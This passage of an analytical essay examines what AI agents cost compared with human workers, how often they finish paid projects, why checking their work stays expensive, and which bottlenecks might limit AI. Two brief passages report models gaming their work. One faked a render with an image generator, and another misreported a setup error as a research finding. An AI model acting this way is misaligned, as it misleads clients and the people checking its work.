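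The formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success. If the agent always fails on certain faults, the company should try it once and, if it fails, give the job to an engineer. On average that costs $90 + 0.5 × $240, or $210. In either case, the agent is worth trying only if its success rate is above $90 ÷ $240, or 37.5 per cent.

The invented $30 is on the high side compared with measured costs. The Decoder reports that tasks in a test of office work cost $10.41 to $17.79 each with Claude Opus 5, depending on how much reasoning the user allowed, and $22.30 with Claude Fable 5. Price lists can be a poor guide to the cost of a task, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 cost 20 per cent more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored text by 75 per cent.

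### How often agents finish paid work

The success rate is the hardest of these numbers to know in advance. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured it on 240 real projects, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. Professionals had spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project and charged an average of $632.60, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compared its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

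In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. Many failures were crude, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By the summer of 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent. In November Anthropic listed Fable 5.2 at 41.3 per cent and the other models in its table at 17.9 to 21.3 per cent.

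Some of the rise between the first two results came from a better setup. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the second accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models.

These figures give a rough break-even cost for an attempt. At a success rate of 41.3 per cent, an attempt at a $632.60 project saves $261 on average before costs, and an attempt at a $200 project saves $83. If running Fable 5.2 cost $150 and checking its work cost $20, an attempt would be worthwhile on the first project but not on the second. It is reasonable to apply the same success rate to large and small projects because the Center for AI Safety found that the newer models it tested did no worse on projects that had taken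 people longer.

The index's own measure of savings, autoflation, is how much less the whole set of projects would cost if each were done by the cheapest method that works. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of finding out which ones failed. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, those costs would easily have exceeded the savings.

### Why checking stays expensive

Evaluators in the original study needed only 11.4 minutes per judgement, compared with 28.9 hours for the work itself, but they could check the agent's work against a finished professional version. A client who needed the agent wouldn't have that version. Mazeika and colleagues also took a majority vote of three evaluators for each project, so each verdict took more than half an hour of labour.

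Replacing the human evaluators with a model hasn't worked so far. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall score for older models matched the human one. It then scored newer models far too high, at 17.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 (people gave 6.3) and 18.8 per cent for Opus 4.8 (people gave 8.3). In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled. Catching this requires opening the 3D file and looking at the shapes, and agents are still weak at using 3D software.

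Epoch AI ran into similar problems with its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models real tasks from the office and marked the results by the standards for employees. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and a person still had to find and correct the rest. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then reported this as a discovery about the models it was testing. A checker who read only the conclusions could miss that mistake. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two newer models didn't meet the employee standard either.

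Epoch AI dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Charts also suit automation because a researcher can check one at a glance.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

Tokens have been getting cheaper much faster than checking has. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost of a fixed score fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a doctoral-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

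The decline is fastest when an ability is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The rate also depends on what researchers measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, and another of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set.

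Better chips explain only a small part of this. The performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 1.5-fold a year, which leaves nearly a factor of nine for everything else, including smaller models that do what larger ones used to do, more efficient software and lower profit margins. For a fixed level of ability, better programs have mattered much more than better hardware.

In the software example, a 13-fold fall in token prices would cut the cost of an accepted fix from $180 to about $125. A second 13-fold fall would save only another $4, because almost all the remaining cost is checking. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article also expects the price of completed, checkable work to fall much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score.

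The decline matters far more for tasks that are still too expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes a hypothetical first AI able to rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fell fivefold a year, the low end of the article's range, reaching $500 would take almost three years.

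### Are the longest tasks getting more expensive?

As old abilities get cheaper, companies buy new ones instead of spending less. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the leading models grows by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to justify for many tasks.

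In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether agents were becoming more expensive relative to people. METR measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ord divided the cost of reaching a time horizon by its length to get an hourly rate, and compared that with $120 an hour for a software engineer.

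| Model | Cheapest hourly rate | Hourly rate on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 at the start of its plateau |
| GPT-5 | about $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 on 90-minute tasks |

Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that METR's trend partly reflected spending that couldn't last. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates based on an older, more expensive model.

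A larger problem is that METR's chart shows the spending limit for each task, not what the agent spends. Suppose an agent finishes most two-hour tasks for $2 each but needs $20 each for a few eight-hour ones. Raising the limit from $2 to $20 lets it finish those long tasks, which raises its measured time horizon to, say, three hours. Dividing $20 by three hours gives nearly $7 an hour, though even the eight-hour tasks cost only $2.50 an hour.

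METR's records of individual runs show much lower costs. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. For the leading models of early 2026, successful runs near the time horizon cost about 3 per cent of what a person would, and that share had not risen as time horizons grew. Capping spending at one thirty-second of the human cost hardly slowed the growth in time horizons, which still doubled about every three months. Models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, so these figures may understate the cost of a typical job. They also exclude the cost of human checking, because METR scores its tasks itself, but they are still strong evidence against Ord's conclusion.

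Long tasks can still become expensive because failed attempts add to the cost. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would complete one in every 16 tasks that are 40 hours long. If tokens cost $15 for each hour of human work, as in the example, each 40-hour attempt costs $600 and each success costs $9,600 on average, twice the $4,800 an engineer would cost.

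Dividing the job into four stages and checking each one gives a very different result. Each attempt at a stage costs $150, and a stage takes two attempts on average, so all four cost $1,200. A one-hour check of each of the eight attempts adds $960, for a total of $2,160. This approach works only if a checker can recognise a bad stage before the next one builds on it. The Remote Labor Index also shows that the assumption of a steady rate of mistakes doesn't fit every kind of work.

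### Do today's prices cover the costs?

Tokens may be cheap only because the seller is losing money on them. Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026, which Fortune summarised in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter…* (2026), suggest that its prices were close to covering its costs. It took in $17 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Prices about 3 per cent higher would have covered that loss if sales volume had stayed the same. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

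Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter at nearly $10 billion. That figure includes training as well as serving customers, so revenue exceeded the cost of serving them by at least $7 billion. Some customers on flat-rate subscriptions may still use more computing than their fees cover, and other companies may be further from breaking even.

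Current prices may not last. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It can pay only if sales keep growing quickly, and if they don't, it may have to raise prices. In the software example, doubling the token price would raise the cost of an accepted fix from $180 to $240, which is what the engineer would cost, so the buyer would save nothing. A buyer who now pays 3 per cent of the human cost, checking included, would still pay no more than 6 per cent after the same increase.

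### A test for a claimed bottleneck

Even when a task pays at today's prices, some scarce resource might stop AI from going much further. Five questions help in judging such a claim:

1. Which resource runs short?
2. How fast does the need for it grow as systems become more capable?
3. At what level does the shortage take effect?
4. What could replace the resource, or reduce the need for it?
5. What observation would show that the claim is wrong?

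The answers help separate shortages that delay AI or raise its price from those that prevent it. For example, Dettmers's forecast that scaling had one or two years left does well on the fifth question because it has a date. A claim that silicon will "never" be intelligent fails the first question if it doesn't specify a resource or a quantity.

A price rise is partly interchangeable with a delay. If the cost of an ability falls 13-fold a year, a shortage that doubles token prices sets progress back about three months, and one that raises them tenfold sets it back about eleven. If the cost falls 4.7-fold a year, the same shortages would set progress back about five months and a year and a half. A shortage prevents a task only if no affordable spending or acceptable wait can overcome it.

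### A proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

Iris van Rooij and colleagues make the most ambitious bottleneck claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, but argue that no feasible method can produce a human-like system by learning from data, because the learning would require too much computation.

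Their proof imagines a learner that receives examples of situations and of what people do in them. It must find a program of limited length that chooses a human-like action in new situations. The program only has to do noticeably better than chance, and the learner's running time must grow only polynomially with the size of the situations. The proof then has three steps:

1. It takes a known hard problem from the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara. A source produces strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Deciding which is true is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.
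2. Suppose the learner existed. Feed it examples from the source, treating the strings as situations and the labels as actions, and test the program it produces on fresh examples. If the program beats chance, the first case is true. If it doesn't, the second is.
3. The learner would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, with the help of random choices. Most theorists believe that is impossible, so they would conclude that no such learner exists.

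Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems made in the near future are at best "decoys".

Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), concerns the second step. The hard sources are artificial, and nothing in the proof shows that human behaviour resembles them. The proof rules out a learner that works on every source a short program could describe, but a developer needs one that works on the data people actually produce. According to Guerzhoy, repairing the argument would require defining "human-like" precisely enough to say which sources count. It would also require accounting for the built-in biases of each learning method, since a method that fails on arbitrary data may do well on data that suit it.

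The objection defeats the proof as it stands. No step in the proof depends on the actions being human, so the same steps would "prove" that no machine can learn to read handwritten digits, if the learner had to cope with every possible way of labelling pictures. Yet neural networks have read digits well for decades.

The bottleneck test gives the same result. According to the proof, the need for a particular resource grows faster than any polynomial in the worst case, but the proof doesn't give a size at which learning becomes impractical. Structure in real data can replace brute computation. Language models are evidence against the claim, because they learn from examples of human writing and predict the next word far better than chance. A defender could reply that the theorem concerns situations of unlimited size, but then it puts no limit on any particular machine.

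### Memory chips

Memory chips are in short supply. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) gives figures from the market research firm IDC. Long-term supply agreements and committed AI orders already take about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 per cent more in 2026, and shipments of both phones and computers to fall about 14 per cent.

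AI companies are getting their memory partly by outbidding phone makers. Even if they took all the memory that now goes to everyone else, their supply would only roughly double. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year, so if memory per operation stayed the same, the extra memory would support about nine months of growth. After that, growth would depend on new factories.

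Designers can also reduce the need by storing weights in fewer bits, compressing the stored attention data, and using smaller models that perform as well as older, larger ones.

The memory shortage has a modest effect on the price of finished work. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* attributes 60 per cent of the cost of owning a large AI data centre to its servers. If memory made up a third of the servers' cost and doubled in price, the whole data centre would cost 20 per cent more. Passing that increase on would raise the cost of the software fix from $180 to $192. For now, the shortage raises prices and slows expansion, and phone buyers pay part of the cost. The claim that memory limits AI would look wrong if memory prices fell back to their 2025 level while AI capacity kept growing at its present rate.

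### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about twice what they use now. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. The total would be about 3 per cent of the electricity the world uses today, so generating it is not the main difficulty. The IEA points to slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, and says planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what local grids can support.

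The added supply for AI is about 43 gigawatts running continuously. In the earlier example of eight H100s serving 127 users of a 70-billion-parameter model, each user's share of the chips' power was 44 watts. Doubling that to allow for cooling and other equipment gives 88 watts. If no power went to training, 43 gigawatts could run almost 500 million such streams of text at once. If the model used ten times as much energy per token, the same supply could still run almost 50 million. Electricity may well limit how many copies of a model can run, but the supply is far larger than a company would need to run one copy that does useful work.

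The price of electricity has little effect on token prices. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spread over five years, the upfront cost is $7.6 billion a year. Even if all the running costs, including electricity, doubled, the total annual cost would rise by only about a tenth.

This gives companies a strong reason to pay extra rather than wait. A finished data centre with no grid connection loses $7.6 billion of its value in a year while earning nothing. Even if on-site generators doubled the cost of power, they would cost much less than waiting. But power equipment is scarce too, so generators may be hard to get, and some projects will start late. If data centres kept opening on schedule where the grid had no spare capacity, that would show that the bottleneck is weaker than the IEA expects.

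### Work that has to wait for results

Some skills depend on results that arrive slowly. The Remote Labor Index excludes such work, including search engine optimisation, in which someone changes a website and waits to see whether search engines rank it higher. Its 41.3 per cent figure therefore does not cover these jobs.

Calendar time is the scarce resource, and the work needs more of it as the number of successive rounds grows. As with the biologist's ten experiments, faster chips can't shorten the wait, but a human specialist would have to wait just as long. The agent may still be cheaper, since nobody pays for its time while it waits.

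Slow results are a bigger problem if the agent has to learn the skill from them. If a search engine takes four weeks to respond to each change, an agent that needed 1,000 results would take 77 years to collect them one at a time. But copies working on 1,000 different websites could collect them in four weeks and train the same model on all of them, which human specialists can't do. This works when many similar cases exist, but much less well for a single central bank or a one-off space mission.

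Researchers can sometimes avoid a long wait by measuring an early sign of success. Doctors can tell within months whether a tumour has shrunk, while survival takes years to observe. But the early sign can mislead, because a treatment that shrinks tumours may not help patients live longer.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that physical research and development will have advanced proportionally less than anything digital by the end of the decade, and that this gap would give companies strong incentives to speed up the physical steps. Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own research, which shows that delays can persist even when AI writes most of the code. A fair test of whether slow feedback limits progress would be to count the rounds of experiments needed to reach a result. If agents regularly needed three where good human teams had needed ten, slow feedback would matter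 much less than it seems to.

### How much the brain rules out

A human brain runs a general intelligence on about 20 watts, at body temperature, with neurons that take milliseconds to respond. Any claimed bottleneck that would also rule out the brain must be wrong. For example, it cannot be true that every generally intelligent system, whatever it is made of, needs a gigawatt of power or a billion sequential steps per second.

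The brain also gives a rough idea of how much computation learning requires. At Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in its first 18 years, a fifth of the computation in Kimi K2's main training run. If that estimate is right, a well-designed learner needs no more computation than companies already buy. But a child starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years and an immense number of animals, so the comparison doesn't show how long people will take to find such a design.

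The brain is much weaker evidence that materials other than living tissue can support human-level intelligence. Chirimuuta argues that transistors might have to use a lot of resources to imitate the properties of living tissue. Whether that would prevent human-level AI on digital chips depends on how many resources it would take.

If machine intelligence required simulating the brain's molecules, neither more money nor a reasonable wait would overcome the hardware bottleneck. The lowest published estimate for such a simulation is 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, which would take 4 × 10^14 H100s. These would draw more power than the Earth receives from the Sun. Even chips 200 times as efficient, roughly the limit for present transistor technology, would need about 400 times the electricity that the world uses.

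The claim that intelligence needs this much detail is also easy to test one job at a time. If an ordinary model does a job to a professional standard, that job doesn't require simulating the brain's molecules. Fable 5.2 has met that standard on 41.3 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Missing biological detail could explain its failures on the rest, but so could poor training, too small a budget or clumsy use of software, which are all much cheaper to fix.
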